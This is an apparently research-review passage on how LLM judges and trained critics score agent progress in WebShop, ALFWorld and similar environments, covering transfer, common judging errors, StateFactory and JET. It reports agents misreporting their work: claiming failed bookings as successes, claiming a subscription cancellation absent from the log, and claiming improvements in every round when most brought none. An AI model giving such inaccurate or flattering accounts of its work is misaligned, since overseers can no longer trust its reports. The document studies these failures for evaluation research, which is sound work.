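### Critics trained in one environment

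A trained critic can learn an environment's labels from examples, including their quirks. Shen and colleagues trained five critics from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one for each environment. Each critic saw 35,000 pairs of trajectories and learned to give the better one, $y_w$, a higher score than the worse one, $y_l$. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

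where *r* is the critic's score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss becomes small when the better trajectory scores well above the worse one. A sixth critic trained on all 175,000 pairs. The table shows the distances of all six in every environment, with the baseline and the prompted judge for comparison.

| Scorer | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
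|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic: ALFWorld | **0.212** | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.414 | 0.476 |
| Critic: ScienceWorld | 0.506 | **0.305** | 0.661 | 0.706 | 0.580 | 0.552 |
| Critic: WebShop | 0.707 | 0.624 | **0.242** | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.597 |
| Critic: BlocksWorld | 0.556 | 0.471 | 0.596 | **0.472** | 0.556 | 0.530 |
| Critic: TextWorld | 0.523 | 0.658 | 0.678 | 0.604 | **0.203** | 0.533 |
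| Critic: all five | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |
| Monotonic baseline | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |

The figures in bold are for the environment in which the critic trained. The distance averages 0.29 there and 0.60 in other environments. Shen and colleagues report an average rise of 138%, but in the published figures the critics' percentage rises average about 130%, and the rise from the first average distance to the second is 109%. The critics transfer poorly. In 16 of the 20 combinations of a critic and a new environment, the critic does worse than the monotonic baseline, and in all 20 it does worse than the prompted judge.

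The best transfer is from ALFWorld to TextWorld, with a distance of 0.414. In both environments, agents take objects, open containers and put things down. The WebShop critic transfers worst, with distances of 0.706 and 0.707 in three other environments, so its scores have almost no correlation with progress. Random scores would correlate weakly with the labels, positively in some pairs and negatively in others, and their average distance would be slightly lower, at about 0.70. The critic may therefore have given nearly the same score to every step, with the undefined correlation counted as zero.

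In their own environments, the critics beat the prompted judge in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, despite being much smaller models. They have learned something that the judge lacks, quite possibly the labelling convention. But they could also have learned to recognise the random agent. For instance, a critic could separate successes from failures without measuring progress if it detected that the agent tends to paste the opening words of a request into the WebShop search box.

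The prompted judge beats even the home-trained critic in TextWorld (0.115 against 0.203) and BlocksWorld (0.363 against 0.472). Shen and colleagues call these two environments structured, so the comparison supports their explanation better than the judge's distances alone do. In BlocksWorld, a small model trained on 35,000 labelled pairs did not learn to work out which moves lead to the goal. Familiarity with the labels evidently does not replace planning, at least for a critic that outputs a score without reasoning first.

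Training one critic on all five environments reduced the overall distance to 0.282, lower than the judge's 0.322. This critic did better than the single-environment critics in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld but not in WebShop or BlocksWorld. However, it had seen examples from every environment in the test, so its result does not show how well it would do in a new one.

### Other evidence on transfer

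Xia and colleagues report much better transfer. In their preliminary experiments, a reward model trained on one task usually also helped to choose among attempts at other tasks. They trained their main model on WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and tested it on six other tasks. On five of those tasks, using the model to choose among five attempts gave a higher score than making a single attempt. In BabyAI, a grid world with doors, keys and boxes, the score rose from 52.1 to 70.6. On the sixth task, a set of formal planning problems, it fell from 37.7 to 33.3.

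The two studies used different measures. To choose well among five attempts, a model only has to give a good one the highest score, whereas a low EPIC distance requires scores that follow the labels at every step. The training data also differed. Xia and colleagues used a competent agent's attempts and trained the model to predict the reward the agent would obtain from each situation. Their model could not succeed just by recognising random behaviour, which may be why more of what it learned carried over.

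Shen and colleagues also tested a critic from the Vision Language World Model (VLWM), a planning system. This critic, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, was trained on VLWM trajectories and none from RewardPrediction. Its overall distance was 0.738, worse than the 0.707 that uncorrelated scores would get.

The VLWM critic had its largest error in TextWorld, where the prompted judges had their smallest, so TextWorld is not easy for every scorer. The critic's distance of 0.896 there corresponds to a correlation of about −0.6, and its 0.823 in ALFWorld to about −0.35, which means it tended to give lower scores as the agent got closer to the goal. Reversing its scores would reduce these distances to roughly 0.44 and 0.57 but increase the distances in the other three environments, where the correlations are weakly positive. Shen and colleagues do not explain why the correlations are negative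 in TextWorld and ALFWorld.

### Differences between text domains and products

The same judge's error rate on finished attempts also varies by domain. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* applied one 7-billion-parameter judge to WebShop and to τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. With a generic rubric, the judge passed 9 of 52 failed attempts in τ-bench (17%) and 23 of 47 in WebShop (49%). Rubrics tuned to each domain lowered these rates only to 12% in τ-bench and 47% in WebShop.

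One possible reason is that some environments report mistakes and others don't. In a τ-bench example, a failed booking returns a message that the payment amount does not add up. WebShop accepts any purchase, so the judge has to recognize a wrong product without an error message. RewardPrediction hardly tests this, because the random shoppers in its printed examples never buy anything.

Error also varies within WebShop. Teng and colleagues tested a judge with a fixed rubric on clothing tasks and on a mixture of 300 garden, 81 beauty, 71 electronics and 48 grocery tasks. Its mean absolute error was 0.158 for clothing and about 0.225 for the mixture. They do not report the error for each category in the mixture, so one category could account for most of the increase.

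The difference in error between clothing and other products may come from the shopping programs rather than the products. The clothing attempts all came from one basic program, while the non-clothing attempts came from that program and many improved versions of it. On the non-clothing tasks, the basic program had an average reward of about 0.31, and the best versions reached 0.70 or more. Since the fixed-rubric judge makes larger errors on good purchases than on complete failures, better shopping alone would raise its average error. A fair comparison would use the same program in every category and match the attempts by reward.

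Teng and colleagues also had a model repeatedly rewrite a judge's code to fit the rewards of clothing purchases. The tuned judge's error was 0.117 on new clothing tasks and between 0.168 and 0.184 on the other products, where it was still more accurate than the fixed-rubric judge on the same attempts. Unlike the critics that moved from one environment to another, this judge worked with the same page layout and reward formula throughout, so what it had learned about partial credit for clothes still applied to rugs and groceries.

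## The mistakes that recur

Researchers have documented six mistakes that judges make, such as undervaluing good purchases or passing an agent because it said it had finished. But the researchers asked the judges for different kinds of answer, and very little of the evidence comes from ALFWorld.

| Mistake | What the judge had to give | Shown in ALFWorld? | Shown in WebShop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores pulled towards the middle | Reward of a finished attempt, from 0 to 1 | No | Yes |
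| Credit for failure | Pass or fail, with a score | No | Yes |
| Motion taken for progress | Progress at each step; in other studies, accept or reject, or a choice between two records | No | Yes, for progress at each step |
| Coarse, jumpy scores | Progress at each step | Described without figures | Described, with a few examples |
| Errors on long records | A choice between two records | No | No |
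| Missed intermediate errors | Fault or no fault | No | No |

### Scores pulled towards the middle

Teng and colleagues break down the errors of their fixed-rubric judge by how well each purchase actually turned out. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored two sets of 500 WebShop attempts to buy products other than clothes, each set produced by a different improved version of the shopping program.

| True outcome | First set, attempts | First set, bias | Second set, attempts | Second set, bias |
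|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total failure (reward 0) | 15 | +0.150 | 22 | +0.152 |
| Partial success | 287 | −0.174 | 297 | −0.152 |
| Exact success (reward 1) | 198 | −0.337 | 181 | −0.243 |

Part of this pattern is unavoidable because scores can only range from 0 to 1, so any error on a worthless purchase is too generous and any error on a perfect one is too harsh. Partial successes are more informative because the judge could err in either direction. In the first set, its mean absolute error on them was 0.252 with a bias of −0.174, which implies that about 85% of the error came from scores that were too low. In the second set, the share was 82%.

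The published averages imply that, in the first set, the judge gave worthless purchases a mean score of 0.15, partial successes 0.42 (their true mean was 0.59) and perfect purchases 0.66. If the mean score rises linearly with the true reward between worthless purchases and partial successes, it matches the true reward at about 0.28, and a purchase worth 0.5 gets about 0.38. The scores are therefore pulled towards a point well below the middle of the scale.

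If the judge had hedged sensibly when it was unsure about a purchase, it would have moved its score towards the mean reward of the attempts (0.74 in the first set), and its overall bias would have been close to zero. The bias was actually −0.23 in the first set and −0.17 in the second. Either the judge expected much worse shopping than it was shown, or it deducted too much for each fault.

One purchase in Teng and colleagues' paper supports the second explanation. The request was for an ivory and blue rug, 2 feet 3 inches by 6 feet, for less than 130 dollars. The agent bought the right rug in the right colour for 100 dollars, but the size was 2 by 8 feet. The true reward was 0.833, which matches five requirements out of six. The judge gave it 0.32. It correctly identified the size as wrong, but it also listed the price as a fault, although the price was 30 dollars below the limit. If the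 price had been too high, the reward would still have been 4/6, or 0.67. The judge's mistake about the price therefore accounts for about 0.17 of the 0.51 gap, and most of the rest comes from how heavily it penalised the faults.

A shopper might side with the judge, since a rug that is two feet too long may not fit the room. WebShop's formula gives every requirement the same weight, and a judge that hasn't seen the formula has no reason to assume this. Some of the harshness is therefore a disagreement about partial credit, like the one over how much credit a walk to the countertop deserves in ALFWorld. This doesn't explain the low scores for perfect purchases, which met every requirement. In those cases the judge must have found faults that the formula doesn't count or withheld credit for things it could not confirm.

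This mistake makes good agents score closer to mediocre ones. The true difference between the average partial success and a perfect purchase was 0.41 in the first set, but the judge's scores differed by only 0.24. Shrinking all differences by the same factor would not affect EPIC distance or rank correlation. However, the judge's rank correlation with the true rewards was only 0.51 in the first set and 0.61 in the second, so it also put many attempts in the wrong order.

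### Credit for failure

With its generic rubric, the judge in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* passed 17% of the failed customer-service conversations and only 2 of the 10 successful ones. These rates are so close that its verdicts were very little help in telling successes from failures.

Three of the failures it passed, all about airline bookings, had scores between 0.85 and 0.90. In one, the agent explained how much the customer would save by downgrading some tickets but never made the change. In another, it said a certificate was "immediately available" without verifying the order. In the third, the agent reported the failed booking with the mismatched payment as a success.

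A fluent closing message is misleading because it directly answers the question the judge was asked. The evidence against it may be one line of tool output much earlier in the log. In the downgrade case there was no such line, so the judge would have had to notice a missing step, as in Fox and colleagues' clinical notes. The same model was both agent and judge, so it may have favoured its own style of writing, but the experiment cannot isolate that effect.

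The paper attributes much of the problem to fluent agents, but its figures only weakly support this. With the generic rubric, the judge passed 7 of 16 airline failures and only 2 of 36 retail failures, so the domain mattered. Among the airline failures, it passed 3 of the 8 from the more elaborate agent and 4 of the 8 from the plainer one. The three cases show that a confident closing can accompany a wrong verdict, but they don't show that fluent agents get more undeserved passes overall.

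Some of the WebShop failures probably earned partial reward, even though the paper defines a failure as a reward of zero. The judge passed about half of the failures, 22 of them with the tuned rubric, and the paper describes the judge's scores as tending towards 0.2 and 1.0. If all 22 had earned nothing and received a score of 1.0, they alone would have produced a mean error of 0.39 across the 56 test attempts, but the reported error is 0.336. Partial reward matters here because passing a purchase worth 0.83 is a much smaller mistake than passing one worth nothing.

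The GPT-OSS judge was also too generous to total failures, but it was too harsh on the other attempts on average. Its overall bias was negative because the first set contained only 15 total failures. If the bias in each group stayed the same, the overall bias would reach zero when 62% of the attempts were total failures, or 55% using the figures from the second set. In the customer-service test, 84% of the conversations had failed. A judge can therefore look harsh when it scores a good agent and generous when it scores a poor one, even if it judges both the same way.

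The small bias on total failures does not rule out serious individual mistakes either. A mean of 0.15 over 15 attempts could come from two scores of 0.9 and thirteen close to zero. Making a judge less harsh can make this problem worse. For example, the judge that Teng and colleagues tuned on clothing purchases gave the same 15 failures a mean score of 0.40.

### Motion taken for progress

An agent that takes many actions produces a longer log even when it makes no progress. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined how well WebShop agents estimate their own progress. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained to shop by reinforcement learning and prompted to give a progress percentage before each action. Their training rewarded successful purchases but not accurate percentages.

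The researchers compared the average estimates for successful and failed attempts at each of the first 15 steps, leaving out attempts with intermediate rewards. If an attempt ended before step 15, they repeated its last estimate for the remaining steps. A six-step attempt contributed its last estimate ten times. This repetition should have widened the gap between successful and failed attempts if the agents could tell how an attempt had ended. The gap was 1.86 percentage points for the smallest model, 1.11 for the middle one and −0.01 for the largest.

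The smallest and largest models had these tiny gaps for different reasons. Only the smallest model clearly mistook taking more steps for making progress. Its estimates rose with the number of steps, and a straight line through the step numbers explained 97% of their variation on average, in both failed and successful attempts. This in effect reproduced the monotonic baseline from RewardPrediction. The largest model's estimates barely changed. In more than 99.8% of its attempts, successful or not, at least half of the steps changed the estimate by less than one point.

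Ma and colleagues also trained agents to reassess their attempts afterwards, and these estimates separated successes from failures by 6 to 32 points. But the agents knew the outcome by then, so the result does not show that they could tell success from failure during an attempt. A separate judge might also estimate progress better than an agent rating itself.

In one of the paper's WebShop examples, the agent misread a page. It saw that the requested colour was available, treated it as already selected and estimated its progress at 80%. Selecting the colour takes a separate click, which the agent had not made. When the prompt included attempts that the same model had scored with hindsight, the agent described the colour as available and estimated 45%.

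In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge can tell if a change is an improvement. An agent repeatedly edited a website's sign-up pages, and a simulator that the agent could not access counted how many users signed up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the changes brought none. The model that wrote the shopping programs for Teng and colleagues also overrated its own work. It gave the programs it selected 0.78 on average, but they earned 0.61.

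In one run, the agent's first three changes to the page raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added a testimonial and other features that designers often recommend, and sign-ups fell to 91. The system relied on the agent's own claims, so it accepted all six changes and recorded six improvements in a row, although each of the last three had made the page worse.

Park and Choi also used a stronger model as a separate judge. It read the complete files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was prompted to reject any change that lacked supporting evidence. The published rates imply that it accepted 9 of 18 changes, that 4 of those 9 reduced sign-ups, and that it rejected 3 of 8 real improvements. In one case it accepted a redesigned top section with a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. The judge could see the page but could not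 tell from it how strongly the simulated users would react to its size.

The same judge made no such mistakes on a second task, where it could check the files for requirements such as an email field, a submit button and a text of 40 to 80 words. The pilot had only three runs for each arrangement, but it suggests that the mistake depends heavily on whether the record contains the evidence of success. If so, judges should make it less often in TextWorld, which gives explicit instructions and confirmations, than in WebShop, which hides its list of attributes.

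Judges can also prefer needless activity when they compare two attempts. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, gave judges pairs of records of agents using software tools on the same task. The judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly, and they tended to reward an agent for repeating a failed call unchanged. When a user changed the request midway, weaker judges gave credit for completing the old plan. The paper gives no rates for these preferences. In ALFWorld, the equivalent mistake would be to raise the score when an agent reopens a drawer it has already found empty.

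### Coarse and jumpy scores

Shen and colleagues describe the scores of their prompted judges as "discrete and volatile", which they attribute to randomness in how language models generate text. But the temperature was almost zero, so most of the jumps in score must come from the judge responding differently as the log grows. The paper does not report how many different scores the judges used or how large the jumps were.

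Two WebShop attempts from Ma and colleagues show how large these mistakes can be. In one, the agent's progress estimate stayed at 0% while it searched without success, jumped to 100%, then fell back to 0% when it recognised that the product it had selected was unsuitable. In the other, the agent mistook a Henley T-shirt for the dress shirt requested. Its estimate went to 100%, fell to 0% after it chose a wrong colour, rose to 50% and ended at 100% with the wrong shirt. Both agents had received the researchers' progress training, so they are not examples of ordinary prompted judges.

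The best prompted judge has an EPIC distance of 0.366 in ALFWorld, and the potato task suggests that coarse scores can explain only a small part of it. A judge that knew the true progress but rounded it to the nearest quarter would have a distance of 0.058 on the potato pair, or 0.110 if it rounded to the nearest half. Random jumps could not plausibly explain the rest, because they would need a standard deviation of about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 to produce a distance of 0.366 on this pair by themselves.

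Both faults matter more when a judge has to compare neighbouring states. With scores rounded to quarters, reaching the countertop and taking the potato both get 0.25, and heating the potato and carrying it to the table both get 0.75. An agent that relied on these scores could not detect that taking the potato was progress. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise the EPIC distance to only about 0.13, but they would make the judge put two neighbouring steps in the wrong order about 12% of the time.

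Teng and colleagues specify that the earlier program wins if two have the same score, but they do not report how often such ties occurred. They compared averages over 500 tasks, which are rarely exactly equal. Ties should be much more common when a judge scores three possible next actions for one agent, because it has only three numbers to compare.

### Long records

Wang and colleagues found that judges' accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The longest single record they list has 29,622 tokens, so the inputs above 32,000 apparently contain two records side by side. Reward models that scored one record at a time lost accuracy more gradually. Wang and colleagues suggest that reading two full records at once is a likely cause of the judges' steeper drop.

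Task difficulty may be another cause, since long records often come from complicated tasks. Wang and colleagues sorted conversations about complex plans into an easier group, whose records averaged about 3,400 tokens, and a harder group, whose records averaged about 6,500. GPT-5 chose the better record in 64% of the easier pairs and 46% of the harder ones, while Qwen-Plus did so in about 68% or 69% of both. With only 73 harder pairs, GPT-5's result is not clearly below chance, but the difference between the two judges suggests that neither length nor difficulty affects all models equally.

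Judges do not always credit failures more often when the record is longer. In the customer-service conversations of *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, the judge with the generic rubric passed 5 of the 18 failures in the shortest third and none of the 17 in the longest third. A long failed conversation may contain more obvious signs of trouble, such as repeated errors. The judge may also have been more likely to fail any long conversation, successful or not. The paper does not give its verdicts on long successful conversations, so this possibility cannot be ruled out.

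The effect should be small for ALFWorld. At 40 tokens per log entry, a fifty-step household attempt takes about 2,000 tokens, which is within the range where accuracy was stable. WebShop pages are longer. Teng and colleagues allow up to 100 steps per attempt, so at 400 tokens per page the longest logs would reach 40,000 tokens and would not fit in the context window of the RewardPrediction judges.

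### Missed intermediate errors

An agent can break the rules and still reach an answer that looks right. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested whether judges detect such violations at a simulated customer-support desk. In each correct run, a scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and checks whether the customer is eligible. It then issues a refund or passes the case on, and writes a reply. Mohammadi inserted a single fault into copies of these runs, such as skipping the eligibility check or refunding the wrong amount. The test set had 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

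Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. This looks like partial success, but the judge was reading exactly the same text as in the corresponding clean runs, and it flagged those just as often. Mohammadi therefore measures detection as a difference:

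$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{its clean original})$$

For faults that did not change the reply, Δ was zero. Mohammadi repeated the test with the same prompt but newer software for running the model. The share of these faults flagged fell to between 20% and 26%, and the model still showed no ability to detect them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that saw every step did no better, flagging 99% of all faulty runs but also every clean one.

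The 14-billion-parameter model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, although with so few clean runs the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%. When the model still saw every step but was told to judge the reply instead, Δ fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still flagged every refund that was unauthorised or lacked an eligibility check, but it missed most cases in which the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

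The judge could check every step and still miss a false statement in the agent's reply. In some of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent follows the procedure and then adds one of four false statements to its message. The judge caught one of these, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one case, it found all six steps correct and passed a reply in which the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the log.

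These results come from fault detection, but a progress judge could make similar mistakes. In ALFWorld, a judge that relied on the last observation could give a cold potato on the table as much credit as a hot one. Relying on the last observation matters less in WebShop if the judge only has to estimate the final reward, since that depends on the purchase and not on the steps leading to it.

Real failures may also be harder to spot than inserted ones. When Mohammadi let the same Qwen model run the support desk, a rule-based checker flagged 13 of its 60 runs. The judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of these 13, along with 4 of the 47 runs the checker had passed. In all 7 runs it missed, the agent had only looked up the order before sending the customer a reply that read as if the matter were settled.

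## Ways to lower the error

Three methods each target a different mistake. StateFactory, from Shen and colleagues, replaces coarse, jumpy scores with a calculated similarity. JET lets a model rewrite the judge's code, which corrects the harsh scores that a fixed rubric gives to good purchases. A third method rewrites only the rubric's text, to give failed attempts less credit. StateFactory scores every step of an attempt, while the other two score finished attempts.

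### How StateFactory scores a step

In StateFactory, the language model describes the current situation and the goal, and a fixed formula computes the progress score by comparing the two descriptions.

After each action, the model reads the new observation and its own record from the previous step, then lists the objects that matter for the task. Each object has an identity, such as "potato", and named attributes, such as a location with the value "The potato is in the agent's hand". The model must quote the phrase that supports each entry. If an object is out of sight, its last known entry stays in the record. The record therefore still includes the hot potato when the agent reaches the dining table and the environment mentions only what is on the table. The model then uses a second prompt to merge the new entries into the record and remove outdated ones.

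A third prompt has the model write the goal in the same form, such as "a potato that is hot and on the dining table". The model must include every requirement at the start. Later it may only link "a potato" to the specific potato the agent has found, or add the next part of a multi-part task. It may not add prerequisites that the task description doesn't mention, such as opening a closed safe.

An embedding model then compares the two descriptions. It turns a phrase into a list of numbers (384 of them here) so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. For an object *k* in the goal and an object *i* in the current state, the attribute match is

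$$\psi(k,i) = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{a \in A_k} \text{sim}(v_{k,a},\, v^*_{i,a})$$

where $A_k$ is the set of attributes the goal requires, $v_{k,a}$ is the required value of attribute *a*, and $v^*_{i,a}$ is the value that object *i* has for the attribute with the most similar name. This lets "position" in one description match "location" in the other. The score for the step is

$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G} \max_i \big[\text{sim}(d_k, d_i)\,\psi(k,i)\big]$$

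where G is the set of objects in the goal and *d* is an object's identity. The identity term limits credit for the wrong object. A hot mug on the dining table has both attributes of the potato in the goal, but if "mug" and "potato" had a similarity of 0.3, the mug would score only 0.3.

### A match for the hot potato

Suppose the goal has one object, the potato, with two attributes. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

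| Step | Match to "hot" | Match to "on the dining table" | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to countertop | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Take potato | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Go to microwave | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Heat potato | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Go to dining table | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Put potato down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to toaster (random) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before the agent heats the potato, the record doesn't list its temperature, so the formula compares "hot" with the potato's location, the only attribute listed, and still gives some credit. Because the formula measures similarity to the goal rather than the work that remains, the score also falls slightly when the agent takes the potato, since "on the countertop" is closer in wording to "on the dining table" than "in the agent's hand" is.

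If every step of the failed attempt scores 0, the EPIC distance for the pair is 0.125. That is a good result despite these faults, mainly because finding the potato immediately separates the successful attempt from the failed one.

### Where the structure helps

StateFactory has an overall distance of 0.297, compared with 0.322 for the plain judge using the same model, gpt-oss-20b at medium effort. To find out which part of the description matters, Shen and colleagues tested three simpler versions. The first uses the raw observation, the second uses a list of relevant sentences, and the third groups those sentences by object without separating the attributes.

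| Environment | Raw text | Relevant sentences | Grouped by object | Full StateFactory | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.288 | 0.391 |
| WebShop | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.374 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.427 | 0.363 |
| TextWorld | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.201 | 0.115 |
| Overall | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.297 | 0.322 |

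Removing irrelevant text brings the largest overall gain. Shen and colleagues explain that one important change in a long description hardly affects the similarity of the whole text. Separating the attributes brings the smallest gain, but without it StateFactory would be worse than the plain judge. A phrase such as "blue mug on the table" mixes colour with location, so a change of location is harder to detect. Separation helps most in WebShop, where a product's colour, size and price are separate requirements.

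The raw-text distance of 0.88 in BlocksWorld corresponds to a correlation of about −0.55, so the score tends to be higher when the agent is further from the goal. One printed task, in which orange starts on red and the goal is to put red on orange, suggests why. The descriptions of the start and the goal share nearly all their words. An agent that solves the task has to take the pile apart, which makes the text less like the goal description, while the agent in the failed attempt never touches the pile.

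Full StateFactory has a lower error than the plain judge in three environments, by 0.08 to 0.10. Its error is higher in the other two, at 0.427 against 0.363 in BlocksWorld and 0.201 against 0.115 in TextWorld. If distances between pairs have the spread assumed earlier, all five differences are at least five standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Shen and colleagues note that plain judges do somewhat better in these two structured environments, because TextWorld tasks resemble a checklist and BlocksWorld lets a judge work backwards from the goal. StateFactory's design probably also widens the gap in these two environments.

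StateFactory's formula does poorly in BlocksWorld because it cannot plan. Most labelled steps there are preparation, and the goal prompt forbids the model to list it. A judge that reasons can work out that unstacking a block is necessary, whereas StateFactory can credit the move only if it makes the description more like the goal. A better description of the goal would not fix this. When Shen and colleagues used the final state of the expert's attempt as the goal, the BlocksWorld distance fell only to 0.40, and the overall distance to 0.28.

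In TextWorld, the goal often lists actions, which StateFactory has to turn into conditions that hold at the end. If it turns "take the knife" into "the knife is in the agent's hand", that condition becomes false when the agent puts the knife on the board. This is a guess based on the prompt, but it would explain why a method built on final states does worse when the goal is a sequence of steps.

### StateFactory needs a capable model

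Raising gpt-oss-20b from low to medium reasoning effort reduces StateFactory's distance from 0.36 to 0.30, and the distance falls by 0.04 to 0.09 in every environment. The same change barely affects the plain judge. At low effort, StateFactory is worse than the plain judge overall, so its advantage with this model depends on the extra reasoning.

With Qwen3-14B, StateFactory's distance is 0.58, which is worse than the 0.540 of the baseline that ignores the text. The plain judge using the same model scores 0.424 without reasoning and 0.349 with it. StateFactory does little better with a larger model without reasoning, Qwen3-30B-Instruct (0.55), but its distance falls to 0.41 with the reasoning version of that model.

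The three prompts contain long lists of rules, so a weak model has many chances to make mistakes. It may omit the potato, keep an outdated location or add a requirement the task doesn't have. Because the record carries over, one mistake can distort every later score.

The choice of embedding model also affects the error. Shen and colleagues tested how well five embedding models recognise a paraphrase. For example, a model should place "The apple is sliced" closer to "Slices of apple are present" than to "The apple is whole". StateFactory's distance was 0.45 with the weakest model, which was right 67% of the time, and 0.30 to 0.33 with the other four, which were right 76% to 83% of the time.

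The upper end of that range is slightly worse than the plain judge. Shen and colleagues also chose the embedding model after comparing these distances on the benchmark, so the published 0.297 is probably a little optimistic. StateFactory improves on the judge in three environments, but its overall lead is small enough that another reasonable choice of embedding model could erase it.

### Letting a model rewrite the judge

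In JET, the method of Teng and colleagues, the judge is a program that extracts evidence from a shopping attempt, prompts a language model (GPT-OSS-120B) for an assessment and adjusts the resulting score. A second model, GPT-5.5, improves this program over 20 rounds.

In each round, GPT-5.5 reads the judge's code and feedback on how it performed on 500 clothing tasks with known rewards, then writes a new version. It may change the prompts, the way the program extracts evidence, the calculations and the final adjustment. The mean absolute error (MAE) on these 500 attempts determines which version the next round starts from. Teng and colleagues choose which version to keep based on the error on another 300 attempts, which GPT-5.5 does not see. They then freeze the judge and measure its error on a further 300.

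A simpler remedy for harsh scores is to leave the judge alone and correct its numbers. *Isotonic calibration* does this by finding the rule *g* that comes closest to the true rewards on labelled examples without ever giving a lower result for a higher score:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_i \big(g(s_i) - r_i\big)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the judge's score and $r_i$ the true reward. Suppose a judge gives four purchases 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and their true rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The two middle rewards are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. The rule then turns 0.2 into 0.1, both 0.3 and 0.4 into 0.4, and 0.5 into 0.8.

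Teng and colleagues fitted such a rule to the fixed-rubric judge's scores for the 500 training attempts. The table compares the judges by MAE. The last column covers purchases of other products by programs that the fixed-rubric judge helped develop.

| Judge | New clothing tasks | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 0.158 | 0.225 |
| Fixed rubric, calibrated | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| Evolved judge | 0.117 | 0.168 |
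| Evolved judge, no fresh model call | 0.115 | 0.153 |

Calibration achieves only about a fifth of the evolved judge's improvement on clothing and almost none of it on other products. It can correct a judge that is always too harsh at a given score, but it cannot separate two purchases with the same score. For example, the fixed-rubric judge gave 0.32 to the rug in the wrong size, which should have received 0.83. Any calibration rule that raised this score would also raise the score of a worthless purchase that received 0.32.

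The comparison with the fixed rubric slightly overstates what the rewriting achieved, because evolution began from a different judge, whose error on the new clothing tasks was already 0.148. Evolution reduced that error by 21%. The reduction was 38% on the training attempts and 40% on the 300 attempts used for selection, so part of the improvement was specific to the data used to develop the judge.

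### What the code learned about WebShop

The last row of the table is for the evolved judge run without its language model, with the fields for the model's answers left empty. Without the model, the error was slightly lower on clothing and clearly lower on other products. The evolved code could predict the reward by itself, and adding the model's answers made the predictions worse.

A program that looks for the right words and divides can come close to WebShop's reward because the formula mostly counts satisfied requirements. Much of the information for the count is on the page, including the price, the selected options and the product description. Yao and colleagues extracted even the hidden attributes from product titles and descriptions, as two-word phrases. For the rug with a reward of 0.8333, the evolved judge gave 0.8329.

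The requests probably made this easier, because Teng and colleagues used synthetic ones built from product attributes, which are likely to name those attributes directly. In the human-written requests of Yao and colleagues, a shopper may ask for sneakers that are "good in rain weather" when the attribute is "waterproof". A language model should recognize this match, but code that matches words would miss it. The low error without a model therefore shows how mechanical the WebShop reward is in this setting, but it is weak evidence about whether code could replace a judge when requests are worded more loosely.

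Teng and colleagues found an even clearer case in PushT, a simulation in which a program pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The true score is the share of the target that the block covers, which can be calculated from the visible positions. GPT-5.5 recovered this formula in the first round, and the judge's error fell to zero. The fixed-rubric judge, in which a model estimated the coverage, had an error of 0.06 to 0.07.

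### More credit for total failures

The evolved judge largely corrects the fixed-rubric judge's harshness towards good purchases. On the two sets of 500 attempts with other products, its bias on partial successes is −0.004 and +0.014, while the fixed-rubric judge scored them about 0.16 too low. Its individual errors on partial successes still average 0.18 to 0.19, but the overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel out. It scores perfect purchases 0.14 to 0.15 too low, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the fixed-rubric judge.

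The judge gives total failures more credit than before, and its bias on them rises from +0.15 to +0.40 in the first set and +0.30 in the second. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can be severely overoptimistic.

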